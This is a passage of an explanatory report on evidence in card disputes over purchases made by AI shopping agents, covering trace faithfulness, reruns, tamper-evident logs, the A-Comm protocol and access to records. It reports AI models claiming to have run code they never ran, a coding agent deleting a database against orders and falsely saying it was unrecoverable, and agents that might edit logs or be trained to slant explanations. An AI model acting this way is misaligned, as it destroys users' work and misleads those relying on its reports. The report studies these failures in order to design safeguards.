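| 28.6% (Young, final answers) | 42% |
| 39.7% (Young, least candid model's traces) | 38% |
| 53.9% (Young, traces after an expert's opinion) | 32% |
| 69.7% (Young, all traces) | 23% |
| 89.9% (Young, most candid model's traces) | 9% |

If a trace from one of the more candid models does not mention a factor, that is real evidence that the factor played no part in the purchase, but its omission from a short message to the customer is almost no evidence of this.

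The starting estimate matters just as much. If the provider's model is known to favour the first listing, the decider might start with an 80% chance that position drove the purchase. Even at the 70% disclosure rate, a trace that doesn't mention position would lower that estimate only to 55%, so position would remain the more likely explanation. Experiments like Allouah's can provide the starting estimate if they tested the model that made the purchase.

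A disclosure is much stronger evidence, but it would be conclusive only if models never invented influences. Young could not measure how often they do, because the study examined only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. If 5% of unaffected traces wrongly reported an influence, a disclosure would raise the 50% estimate to 93%. If 20% did, it would raise the estimate to 78%.

Leading questions can increase false admissions. Suppose "You just picked the first one, didn't you?" gets a yes from 90% of agents that did so and 60% of agents that did not. A yes would then raise the estimated probability that the agent did so from 50% to only 60%. Disclosures in a trace avoid this problem because the model wrote them before anyone complained.

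All these figures rest on the doubtful assumptions that rates from multiple-choice questions carry over to shopping and that models can report the influence of a product's position at least as easily as that of a professor's opinion. If models disclose position less often than other influences, a rationale that doesn't mention it is even weaker evidence than the table suggests that position had no effect. A bare mention in the trace, such as "sponsored, listed first", is also not a disclosure, because it doesn't show that what the model read affected its choice.

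### Rerunning the purchase with one thing changed

A provider can test whether a feature influenced the purchase without relying on the agent's explanation. It gives the same model the same request and pages with that one feature changed, then checks whether the agent still buys the $189 pair. Researchers use the same approach to measure influence.

A single rerun proves little, because language models choose partly at random. As *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, to an identical input. The tester therefore has to run each version repeatedly. Suppose the agent buys the pair in 40 of 50 runs with the original page and in 10 of 50 with the pair moved to last place. The gap is 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. With only five runs of each version, four purchases against one would be unconvincing,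 because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

These results measure the agent's general tendency, but they can also be used to estimate what decided the disputed purchase. Of every 40 purchases made with the original page, at most about 10 would still have happened if the pair had been listed last. Position therefore decided at least 30 of them, so there is at least a 75% chance that it decided the disputed purchase.

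Reruns can also test the agent's explanation. "It was the best rated" implies that the agent would have chosen differently if another suitable pair had been rated higher. The tester can raise a competitor's rating from 4.6 to 4.9 stars, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the agent switches. If it keeps buying the $189 pair as often as before, the rating was probably not the reason.

A test can miss a cause of the purchase, depending on which features it changes. If a high rating and first place were each enough to secure the purchase, removing either one would make no difference, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both at once would reveal the mistake. A tester who examines only position and rating may also miss a preference for the brand. Buecheler and colleagues guard against some of these errors by matching the products, putting each one first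 equally often and moving the seller's sentence from one product to the other.

If the merchant has changed its page since the purchase, the tester needs the logged copy and the other search results, because a rerun on the live site would test a different purchase.

Replacing the model is a more serious obstacle. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version to the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A rerun on the new version would have given the wrong answer about a purchase the old one made. The provider would need to keep old models available for as long as customers can bring disputes, or at least test each model before retiring it.

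Reruns are too expensive for most individual chargebacks. If each attempt at the purchase costs 20 cents in computing, the 100 runs in the example cost $20, about twice what a US issuer spends on a dispute, and that excludes the cost of setting up the test and reading the results. A general test of each model version is more affordable because the provider can spread the cost over many disputes. Buecheler and colleagues needed 1,152 short trials to measure one kind of wording on one model.

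## Whether the log is complete and unaltered

Rerunning the headphones purchase requires the shopper's request and the pages the agent read, so it depends on a reliable action log. Models sometimes report actions they never took, so a log the model writes as it goes may be inaccurate, though it could save the provider some engineering work.

In April 2025 the research group Transluce described its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, yet it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside the chat. In another conversation it gave a user a large number and claimed to have checked that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. Transluce suggested, as one possible explanation, that the model did not receive its own reasoning from earlier turns, so it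 answered questions about how it had reached an answer without access to that reasoning. Shopping agents could have the same limitation.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent's messages correctly reported the deletion but also included a false claim that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. A reader could not have told from the wording which statement was true.

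When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in typical ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, down from 4.8% for o3. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, and o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These figures don't cover shopping, and today's models may do better. Even so, a 2% error rate is high for a record used to establish whether an agent opened a returns policy.

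### Logging outside the model

The software around the model can write the log instead. It should store the log where the agent's tools cannot reach it, because an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the log.

A log's completeness also depends on where the software captures events. A relay between the agent and the internet can record each web page exactly as it arrived, but the agent's software may then shorten the page before the model receives it. If the software removed the words "final sale", someone reading only the relay's log could wrongly conclude that the model received the notice. A log that keeps both versions of the page would show that the notice was removed before the page reached the model.

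Recording can also fail halfway through a purchase. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a format for agents' records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The proposal requires software to report any failure to record, because a silently dropped entry later looks the same as an action that never happened. It lets operators decide whether the agent may continue after such a failure. Stopping seems better for a shopping agent, since a delayed order does the shopper little harm and an unrecorded one may be impossible to dispute.

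### Five events in a chain

Software can make the log tamper-evident by hashing each event along with the hash of the entry before it, which chains the entries together. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shopper asks for returnable headphones under $200 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent receives search results, with the $189 pair marked "sponsored" | 7c1e | b04a |
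| 3 | Agent opens the product page, which contains "final sale" | b04a | 39d2 |
| 4 | Agent adds the pair to the basket | 39d2 | e85f |
| 5 | Agent places the order | e85f | 1a6b |

Suppose someone at the provider deletes "final sale" from entry 3 in January. A checker recomputes the hash of every entry and gets c7f0 for entry 3 instead of the stored 39d2. The other four hashes match, so the checker also learns which entry was changed.

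The editor can hide this by storing c7f0 as the hash of entry 3. Entry 3 now passes, but entry 4 still gives 39d2 as the previous hash, so the link between them fails. Correcting that link changes the hash of entry 4, which breaks the link to entry 5. A computer can recompute the hashes of entries 3 to 5 in a fraction of a second. Every check then passes, and the log ends in a new hash, such as 60ae. Only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 1a6b, can detect the change.

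In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records this way to stop people from backdating documents, even with the help of the timestamping service. Their design also relied on people outside the service holding some of the hashes.

A digital signature on each entry protects the log against changes by anyone who lacks the secret signing key, but it does little to restrain the provider, which has the key. As Msebenzi notes, anyone with the key can produce a chain of entries that passes every check.

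Schneier and Kelsey (1999) addressed the risk that someone later steals the key. After each entry, their software replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Because the hash can't be reversed, a thief who gets the current key can't forge earlier entries. This would protect the headphones log against a hacker who broke in after the purchase, but not against a provider that had secretly kept the first key.

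Somebody could also delete entries 4 and 5, and the remaining three would still form a valid chain. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, another proposal to the IETF, warns that chaining alone does not prevent this. The bank's payment record would expose a log that stopped before the order, but not the loss of a later entry, such as a message in which the agent told the shopper that the headphones were returnable.

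### Proving one entry among a million

A provider with a million purchases on file needs to prove facts about one without disclosing the others. A simple hash chain makes this difficult, because a checker who trusts only the latest hash has to go through every entry after the disputed one.

A Merkle tree shortens the work of checking a log. For eight purchases, with the headphones third, the software hashes each purchase log and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, reducing eight hashes to four, then two, then one. The last hash, called the root, depends on all eight logs.

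To prove that the headphones log (log 3) is in the tree, the provider supplies three other hashes: the one for log 4, the one for logs 1 and 2 together, and the one for logs 5 to 8 together. The checker combines them in order with the hash of log 3 and compares the result with the root. Cryptographers call the supplied hashes an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of logs adds one hash to the proof, so proving that one log is in a tree of a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

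A consistency proof shows that the provider has only added to the tree. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the tree had four logs. When the tree has eight, the provider supplies the hash for logs 5 to 8. If that hash and the old root combine to give the new root, the first four logs have not changed.

Crosby and Wallach found in 2009 that proving a randomly chosen event was present in a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but only three kilobytes with their tree. An ordinary processor can hash a one-megabyte log in a few milliseconds.

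Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed in the early 2010s, uses the same two proofs on a large scale. It keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, and website owners catch false entries by searching those logs for certificates they never requested. Shopping logs can't be checked in the same way because shoppers wouldn't want their purchases made public, so the shopper may be the only person able to recognise a false entry about their own request.

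### Clocks and outside witnesses

The provider's own clock is weak evidence of when it made an entry, and Msebenzi forbids checkers to treat such a time as evidence of when an action happened. A timestamping service can provide stronger evidence. The provider sends the service a hash of the log, and the service adds the time and signs both. The log must then have existed by that time, although the events in it could be older or could never have happened.

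A timestamp does not show that a log is the only version. A provider could timestamp two versions of the headphones log on 2 December, one with the final-sale notice and one without, and decide later which to produce. It could also give one version to the shopper and the other to the bank. Both versions would pass every check, and neither recipient could detect the problem alone.

Outside witnesses make it harder for a provider to show different people conflicting versions of the log. Each witness keeps the latest root it has signed and signs a new one only if given a consistency proof from the old one. If there are three witnesses and checkers require two signatures on each root, two conflicting roots need four signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If checkers require four signatures out of five, the provider would need three dishonest witnesses.

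Witnesses should be independent of the provider. *VCAP* (Stone, 2026), which proposes a system for payments between AI agents, identifies a conflict of interest when a marketplace controls the verifier whose results release the money. It recommends outside verifiers that both sides choose. A shopper buying a pair of headphones is unlikely to negotiate over witnesses, so the card network might have to choose them.

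Witnesses don't stop a provider from putting both versions of the headphones log into the same tree. A bank that received an inclusion proof for one would not know about the other. The provider could rule this out by sending the log's latest hash to the bank with the payment, which would tie the order to one version. Msebenzi sketches a related link between an action record and a payment, but had not confirmed it for any payment system by July 2026.

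Timing limits all these protections. If the provider sends its root to witnesses at midnight, it can freely rewrite the log of a 3.15 pm purchase until then. The risk is small in most disputes because shoppers rarely complain on the same day, but a provider that noticed its mistake at once would have time to remove the evidence.

### Accurate copies of wrong entries

Together, these protections let a checker establish that an entry has not changed since the provider signed it or an outsider received its hash, but not that the entry was true when the provider made it. Msebenzi acknowledges that dishonesty at the time of signing is not detectable. The chain would also preserve an honest error, such as the logging software copying "30-day returns" from an advertisement for another product.

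The checks also can't detect an event that was never logged. Suppose the agent opened the merchant's returns policy in a second browser window that the logging software did not cover. The log entries would still be numbered 1 to 5 without a gap. The merchant's web server might have recorded the visit, so it is worth comparing its records with the log. But if the agent read a copy of the policy that its provider had stored earlier, the merchant would have no record of that either.

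Signing a rationale also does not make it faithful. If the provider signs and timestamps "It was the best rated" and three witnesses hold the hash, a bank can be sure only that the text existed by the time on the timestamp and has not changed since.

### The A-Comm Evidence Protocol

The A-Comm Evidence Protocol is the most detailed public attempt to apply these methods to card disputes. Version 1.1.0, which A-Comm (2026) dated 10 April, defines eight kinds of record:

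| Record | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Discovery | An AI platform showed the product |
| Referral | The shopper arrived from that platform |
| Intent | The product and quantity selected |
| Delegation | The agent's spending limit, permitted merchants and time window |
| Policy | The merchant's own check of the order |
| Consent | Approval of the items and total price |
| Authorization | The payment processor's approval |
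| Fulfilment | Shipping and delivery |

Each record is signed and contains the hash of the previous record. The payment approval seals the chain, and after that software may add only delivery records.

Despite its length, the protocol would leave out parts of the headphones dispute. The delegation record has no field for return terms, and the protocol has no field for the text of the product page. The intent record has an optional field for the shopper's request in their own words, so the word "returnable" would be recorded only if the merchant's system received it and stored it there. The protocol's four transaction types cover purchases through the merchant's own chat or voice agent and through a standard checkout, but a purchase through a shopper's outside agent fits neither very well.

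Under the fuller A-Comm specification, version 1.0.1, the merchant's server signs the records of the shopper's intent and of the basket, while signatures from the shopper or the agent are optional. Much of the file in a chargeback therefore comes from the merchant, who wants to keep the money. A-Comm grades every field to help reviewers allow for this. A payment processor's transaction number is graded "deterministic", a verified signature "attested", a guess from web traffic about which AI platform sent the shopper "inferred", and an unsupported statement by the merchant "asserted".

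That grading may be the protocol's most useful idea for banks, because a signature on a whole record makes its weakest field look as reliable as its strongest. But the specification recommends treating deterministic fields "as fact", which is hard to reconcile with A-Comm's July announcement that the protocol assigns no weight to evidence.

Some records could mislead a bank even though they are unaltered and every signature is valid. If a merchant in a pilot has no system for checking orders, A-Comm's software automatically creates the policy record with the result "approved", although nobody has checked the order.

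The test for missing records also has a fault. According to the main text of version 1.1.0, a purchase that starts with an AI platform's recommendation and goes through an agent should produce eight records, but the sample code at the end of the document checks for seven. A sample report for such a purchase lists seven records, omits the delegation record, and still marks the chain as complete. A bank relying on that result would not learn that the evidence of the agent's limits was missing.

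The bank may also not receive the full hash chain. A-Comm explains how to submit the evidence through the payment processor Stripe, which accepts about 1,500 characters in each field. The software therefore sends a written summary with a statement that the chain is valid and only the first few characters of each hash. An analyst can't recompute the hashes from this, so they have to trust the merchant's summary or ask for the full file.

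A-Comm's founders previously led payments work at Visa. Its investors include individual leaders from Visa, Mastercard, American Express and several banks, but their private investments do not commit their employers to accept the format. The company took public comments on a new draft from 13 July to 14 August 2026 and promised to respond publicly to each. In October it announced a consortium to govern the protocol as an independent, neutral body. That should make the protocol easier for competitors to adopt, though no issuer has to read the records.

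### SCITT and receipts for hidden reasoning

The IETF's architecture for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) describes a general way to register records with an outside party. A company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can later confirm that the service admitted it. The service does not have to verify that the statement is true.

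Emirdag's *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (2026), the Veridic proposal that stores only a hash of the reasoning trace, adapts this to AI agents. The agent's operator signs a record of each important action, such as a payment, and an independent custodian stores it. A checker then recomputes the hash of the record's contents and the link to the previous record, verifies the signature and looks for gaps in the numbering.

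The record also stores hashes of what each tool received and returned, instead of the material itself. If the provider later produces the headphones trace, a bank can check it against its hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten it since the purchase. A provider could therefore keep its traces from competitors until a dispute required one. But if the provider has deleted the trace, the bank can prove that some reasoning existed but can't recover its content. A deleted product page can't be recovered from its hash either, so somebody has to store the originals for as long as a dispute is possible.

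This design could slow an agent down slightly, because each record depends on the one before and the software must finish them in order. In one version, the custodian assigns the numbers and the software waits for a reply each time. If each reply took 50 milliseconds, a shopping trip with 40 separate records would take two seconds longer. That delay is tolerable when the agent is buying headphones but might matter when it is buying concert tickets.

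### Hardware that can identify the model

A signature shows which key signed a record, but not which program was using the key. A provider could tell a bank that its best model bought a pair of headphones when a cheaper one did. The difference would matter if someone reran the purchase decision, because even an update to the same model can reverse its preference for one part of a page.

Some computers store hashes of their software in a security chip as they start up and load it. These can include a hash of the file containing the model. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs the hashes with a key that is supposed never to leave it, and a checker compares them with the expected ones. The checker also sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so the provider can't reuse an old result.

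Sokolov proposes linking these results to a record of what the agent did. The main example is an agent with permission to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount. A bank could check the permission, the payment and the state of the machine together, without seeing the model's reasoning. Sokolov cautions that this does not make an agent's report of its own action an independently observed fact.

The evidence that this works is still thin. Sokolov tested it with software that imitates a security chip, and checked the results with an existing open-source program. The program accepted the expected software, flagged different software, and rejected a result with one byte changed. The trial did not test the most obvious way to cheat, which is to reuse an old result, and the checking program did not compare the random numbers.

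Protected hardware seems to slow language models only slightly. Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that running models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced their throughput by 4% to 8%. The hardware's security is less certain. In October 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by monitoring the memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine, but in a dispute with an agent provider, the company under suspicion may have that access.

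Attestation also identifies a model only by its hash. It can confirm that a rerun uses the same model that bought the headphones, but not that the model could read return policies well.

### Privacy and the duty to delete

A complete log can reveal private information about a shopper. A request for headphones that "fit over my hearing aids" discloses a health condition, and an agent that checks a calendar for a delivery date may record somebody's appointments. European data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need and gives people a right to have it deleted, except where a company needs it for legal claims. A chain that breaks when anyone removes an entry makes those duties harder to meet.

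A-Comm has not fully reconciled keeping records with deleting them. Its specification includes database code that rejects every attempt to delete a record, but also recommends automatic deletion after 24 months. It allows retention periods as short as 12 months, even though it justifies retention by a 120-day dispute window and 18 months of appeals, a total of about 22 months.

A provider can avoid much of the conflict between deleting data and keeping the log verifiable by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. To delete a shopper's request, the provider erases the text and leaves the hash, so every check on the chain still works. Once the text is erased, nobody can use the request as evidence.

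A plain hash does not always hide the original data. If a log contains the hash of a ten-digit phone number, a single graphics card can try all ten billion possibilities within seconds and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random value before hashing and to erase that value along with the text. Emirdag specifies a plain hash of each removed item, so phone numbers and postcodes could be guessed. A-Comm protects customer identifiers better by mixing in a secret that each merchant holds, but the merchant can still connect the records to a person, so for the merchant they remain personal data.

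Redaction removes sensitive details before the provider signs the record. Emirdag requires at least one redaction in every payment record and keeps a hash of the original, so anyone who still has the original can prove what the record left out. But the software can also remove evidence along with the private detail. Suppose the shopper had written, "They must be returnable in case they don't fit over my hearing aids." A filter that deletes the whole sentence would protect the shopper's health information but also erase the condition that the agent broke. Unless the shopper kept a copy of the message, the hash of the deleted sentence would not help recover the $189.

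## Who holds the records, and who loses when they are missing

A shopper who kept no copy of that message would have to get it from the agent provider. A merchant defending the charge would usually have to ask the same company. The provider knows the most about the purchase but has no part in the chargeback, so it has no deadline to meet and no money at risk.

### Who can see each record

The table shows the usual position when a shopper's own agent buys from an unrelated shop and nobody has yet submitted evidence, though the details vary by product.

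| Record | Shopper | Agent provider | Merchant | Issuer | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sees the terms when approving | Holds it | Sees it if the payment scheme sends it | Payment terms at most | Payment terms at most |
| Action log | May see parts of it in the app | Holds it | Has only its own server's records | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reasoning trace | Often sees a summary | Holds it, unless it has deleted it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
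| After-the-fact explanation | Gets one by asking | Holds a copy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A missing mandate mainly hurts the merchant. If the shopper tells the bank "I did not authorise this", the merchant has to show that the shopper did, and loses by default if it can't. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa intends to handle agent disputes under essentially the same rules as other disputes, so the merchant would get no allowance when another company holds the evidence.

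A missing action log mainly hurts the shopper. To recover the $189 from the agent provider, the shopper has to show what the agent read and ignored, and the proof is on the provider's servers.

Merchants may not know which provider to ask. Chargeflow cites a report by the security firm Arkose Labs, which found that only 2.3% of legitimate AI agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026 carried a verified signature. ChatGPT's agent was the exception, at 78.4%. Visa's record-keeping rules bind the provider but give the merchant no right to the records, so a merchant's access depends on its agreement with the provider.

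Many shops have no such agreement. On 28 September, Shopify, whose software runs online stores, began letting AI agents in a shopper's browser complete checkout once the shopper agrees. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, reports that this works without merchants turning it on and that Shopify's documentation describes no way to turn it off. A small shop can therefore receive its first agent order without having dealt with an agent provider.

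### What merchants get from OpenAI and Shopify

With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI holds the record a merchant most needs, which is the record of the shopper's approval. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the terms, explains that OpenAI must ask the shopper again if anything important changes before payment. Return terms are not among the details a shopper approves, so if the merchant made an item final sale between approval and payment, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to ask again.

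The wallet needs no special connection to the shop, because the agent fills in the ordinary checkout page. The shop receives an order and a token whose last four digits may differ from those on the shopper's card. A merchant that searches its orders for the card digits in a customer's complaint may therefore not find the order.

Chargeflow found little public detail about exports for individual orders, so it advises merchants to request the approval record from OpenAI in writing. OpenAI has good reason to cooperate because it wants shops to accept its agents, but it has less reason to hand over a log showing that its agent overlooked a return condition.

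A merchant could try to compel disclosure. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a procedure for civil subpoenas and other civil requests for user data. But a subpoena normally requires a lawsuit, and a chargeback is not a lawsuit. A merchant with nine days to respond to a $189 chargeback does not have time to sue.

OpenAI's earlier system for buying inside the chat also left disputes to the merchant. *Agentic commerce in production*, the Agentic Commerce Protocol's copy of the merchant guide, tells merchants to handle chargebacks themselves and to notify ChatGPT when a chargeback's status changes. An agent provider that receives such notices knows about the dispute before anyone asks it for an explanation.

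On 25 November, Shopify announced that it now gives merchants more evidence to fight chargebacks on agent orders (PYMNTS, *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks*, 2026). Shopify runs the checkout, so it can document what happens there, such as a changed delivery address or the shopper's confirmation. But the shopper's conversation with an outside agent takes place elsewhere, so Shopify would receive the word "returnable" only if the agent passed it on.

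### Records that expire before the claim does

Even a cooperative provider can't supply a record it has deleted.

| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversation the user deletes, under OpenAI's 2025 practice | Removed within 30 days |
| US billing-error claim on a credit card | 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge |
| Order confirmation under Visa's agent rules | Available for at least 120 days |
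| Usual Visa chargeback | 120 days |
| Report of an unauthorised payment in the EU or UK | Up to 13 months |
| Some card claims over non-receipt or interrupted service | Up to 540 days, according to Chargeflow |
| Breach of contract claim in England | Six years |

A provider that deleted its logs after 120 days would have none left for a British shopper who complained in the sixth month. Storage costs hardly justify deleting them that early. Two million logs of one megabyte each would take up two terabytes and cost about $46 a month to store, at a common cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Privacy is a better reason to delete, but a provider could address much of that concern by keeping only the purchase records from each conversation.

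Shoppers can also destroy their own evidence. Someone who clears their chat history in January may erase their request for returnable headphones before disputing the charge in March.

### What shoppers can demand to see

US law gives shoppers a right to see some of the evidence a bank used to reject their claims. Under Regulation E, a bank that rejects a debit card claim must explain its findings in writing, tell the customer that they may request the documents it relied on, and promptly provide copies if asked. Regulation Z requires a credit card issuer to give its reasons and, on request, documentary evidence that the customer owes the money.

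The debit card rule is broader. If a bank rejected the headphones claim because the agent's reasoning trace mentioned the final-sale notice, a debit card user could demand the trace, since the bank relied on it. A credit card user would be entitled to the reason, but the bank could argue that the order and the approval were enough to prove the debt. ChatGPT Wallet currently accepts only credit cards, according to PyTorchKR, so its users have the narrower right.

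Neither regulation covers a record the bank never had, so the shopper has to get it from the provider. In the EU and the UK, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. California gives residents a similar right, and companies have 45 days to respond. A merchant can't use either law to get the shopper's log, but the shopper could obtain it and send it to the bank.

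The shopper's request is clearly personal data, but the status of the reasoning trace is less certain. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. In *YS and Others* (2014), it held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not in itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts it contained about the applicant were. By analogy, "the user wants to be able to return them" should count as personal data, but a provider might be able to withhold a general comparison of two products' battery life.

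Providers may also call their traces trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring, the EU Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the individual's interest in access. That process takes far longer than a chargeback allows.

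A shopper who waits for a complaint against the provider to finish can lose their rights against the card issuer. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* allows 60 days to settle a complaint before either side may start arbitration. If the first statement showing the headphones went out on 15 December, the Regulation Z deadline would be 13 February. A complaint to OpenAI on 20 December could run until 18 February, so the shopper should write to the issuer at the same time.

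### Relying on a trace the shopper cannot see

If a provider offered the bank a trace on condition that the shopper never sees it, the bank could not, under Regulation E, accept that condition and then base its decision on the trace. English courts are also restricted in using secret evidence. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a court can't hear evidence in secret from one party in an ordinary civil trial unless Parliament has allowed it.

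The rules of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service let an ombudsman accept information in confidence and give the other side an edited version or a summary. This could work for a trace that contains security details, provided the summary includes everything that counts against the shopper.

Secret traces raise concerns about both fairness and accuracy. If a trace contains the line "user does not mind final sale", the shopper may be the only person who knows they never said so, and they can't correct a line they can't see. A bank should therefore not reject a claim because of an undisclosed trace, though it could use the trace as a lead. For example, if the trace mentions a notice on the product page, the bank can ask for the logged page and show that to the shopper instead.

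### How a provider can shape the explanation

The company whose agent made the mistake usually decides which explanation others receive, and it has a stake in that explanation. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's terms require users of its Dots agents to give clear instructions and make them liable for the agents' transactions. An explanation such as "you did not specify return terms" would therefore help any provider with similar terms.

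A moderately useful explanation can become almost worthless as evidence if the provider can choose which explanation to release. Suppose an agent is later asked to explain what it did. If it checked the return terms, it claims to have done so 60% of the time, and if it didn't, it makes the same claim 20% of the time. For a decider who starts with a 50% estimate that the agent checked, one such claim raises the estimate to 75%. Now suppose the provider asks ten times and releases the most helpful answer. If the answers are independent, the provider will almost always get the claim when the agent did check, but will also get it 89% of the time when the agent did not. The released answer then raises the estimate only to 53%.

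Shoppers can do this too, by repeatedly asking the agent whether it ignored their instructions until it apologises, and then sending the bank a screenshot of the apology.

Training is harder to detect than selection. A provider might reward its model for explanations that lead to fewer complaints, without intending to deceive anyone. If the model learns to stress ratings and leave out sponsored positions, all ten answers may agree, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

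### Equal access to the same record

One remedy is to give both sides any record that either uses. In the headphones dispute, the merchant would see that the shopper had asked for a returnable pair, and the shopper would see that the agent had opened a page marked "final sale". Each could point out mistakes the other had no reason to mention.

Both parties to a dispute need the same original record from the agent, though TinyFish argues that they need different things from it. The shopper needs a plain-language account to compare with the request, while the merchant needs machine-readable proof of authority. A provider could produce a separate version for each, but the versions might disagree, and each recipient would need a way to check theirs against the original log.

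Sharing the log has a drawback for the shopper, because the merchant would learn that someone who paid $189 had been willing to spend $200, and perhaps which rival shops the agent had considered. Limiting access to entries about the disputed order would reveal less, although those entries may include the spending limit. Equal access also would not correct a slant that comes from the agent's training, because both sides would receive the same explanation.

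### The whole log or none of it

Another remedy would stop a provider from releasing only the parts of a record that help it. Federal Rule of Evidence 106 is a milder version of this for US courts. If one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part that in fairness should be considered at the same time.

Under such a rule, the provider of the headphones agent could not submit the line where the agent compared ratings and withhold the line about the final sale. The fairness test also works better than requiring the complete log, which may run to many pages and include private matters unrelated to the purchase.

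The weakness of this remedy is that a provider can release nothing. A provider whose log shows a plain mistake will prefer to withhold it, so the remedy works only if withholding the log carries a penalty.

### One explanation, recorded at the time of purchase

A provider could have its agent write one explanation when it places the order and send a hash of it to the bank with the payment. The explanation "It was the best rated" would then date from 2 December, before the shopper complained, and any later change to it would be detectable, so the provider could not ask the agent for ten explanations in January and submit the best one.

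This is cheap because software can do it automatically for every order. It also protects the provider against a shopper who later extracts an apology with leading questions. But the provider could generate several explanations and choose among them before sending the hash, unless the rules require it to use the first one. It would also have to keep the explanation itself.

### Drawing conclusions from a missing record

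Courts have long held missing evidence against the person who should have produced it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them and showed otherwise.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what US federal courts can do when a party loses electronic records. It applies when the party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. The committee that drafted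 the rule reasoned that carelessly lost information might have favoured either side.

Suppose the headphones provider deletes all logs after 90 days and the shopper first complains on day 100. If the provider had no reason to expect a lawsuit, it had no duty under the rule to keep the log, and the rule gives the shopper no remedy. If the shopper complained on day 10 and the provider still let the log be deleted, a court could let the shopper present evidence about the loss. If an employee read the log and then erased it to defeat the claim, the court could presume that the log proved the agent's mistake. Routine deletion is by far the most likely of these cases, so a minimum retention period would help more shoppers than the presumption would.

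When a provider has a log but refuses to release it, the right conclusion depends on which logs it usually releases. Suppose half of all disputed purchases involve an agent's mistake, and the provider releases 90% of the logs that clear its agent but only 10% of those that show a mistake. Nine out of ten withheld logs would then show a mistake. If the provider instead withholds every log to protect privacy, its refusal is not evidence either way, and the chance that the agent made a mistake stays at 50%.

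In a chargeback, the inference from a missing log could easily be drawn against the wrong party. The merchant never had the agent's log, so an issuer that held the missing log against the merchant would be punishing the merchant for another company's decision. The Financial Ombudsman Service can take account of a party's failure to provide information, but in a complaint about a card payment that party is normally the bank, which may not have the log either. A card network could instead make the agent provider reimburse whoever lost the dispute because the provider had deleted or withheld a record it was required to keep.

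The issuer can apply the principle more directly to its own customer. A shopper who claims to have asked for returnable headphones can often find the message in the app within seconds. If they still have it and refuse, without a good reason, to show it, the issuer can fairly count that against them. The issuer should ask for only that message, and should do so as soon as the shopper complains, before anyone deletes the chat.

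## What the person or program deciding the dispute does with an explanation

Once the issuer has the shopper's message, someone has to compare it with the merchant's reply and any explanation from the agent. A US bank spends about $10 on a dispute, which would pay for 20 minutes of an analyst's time at $30 an hour and leave nothing for software or supervision. Software may also read the file before any person does.

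### How issuers decide

Banks don't investigate every dispute. Escalent, which surveyed 100 chargeback executives at US issuers in September 2025, describes simple rules, such as value thresholds, for choosing which disputes to pursue. Banks also refund small sums to valued customers as a courtesy, without pursuing the merchant. Most smaller issuers hire outside firms to handle chargebacks, so the person reading an agent's log may work for a contractor.

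Banks also have a commercial reason to refund. In the same survey, 76% of issuers saw customers use their cards more after winning a dispute that didn't involve fraud, and 27% saw customers use them less after losing one. A bank might therefore refund a good customer's $189 without anyone reading the agent's explanation for choosing the headphones.

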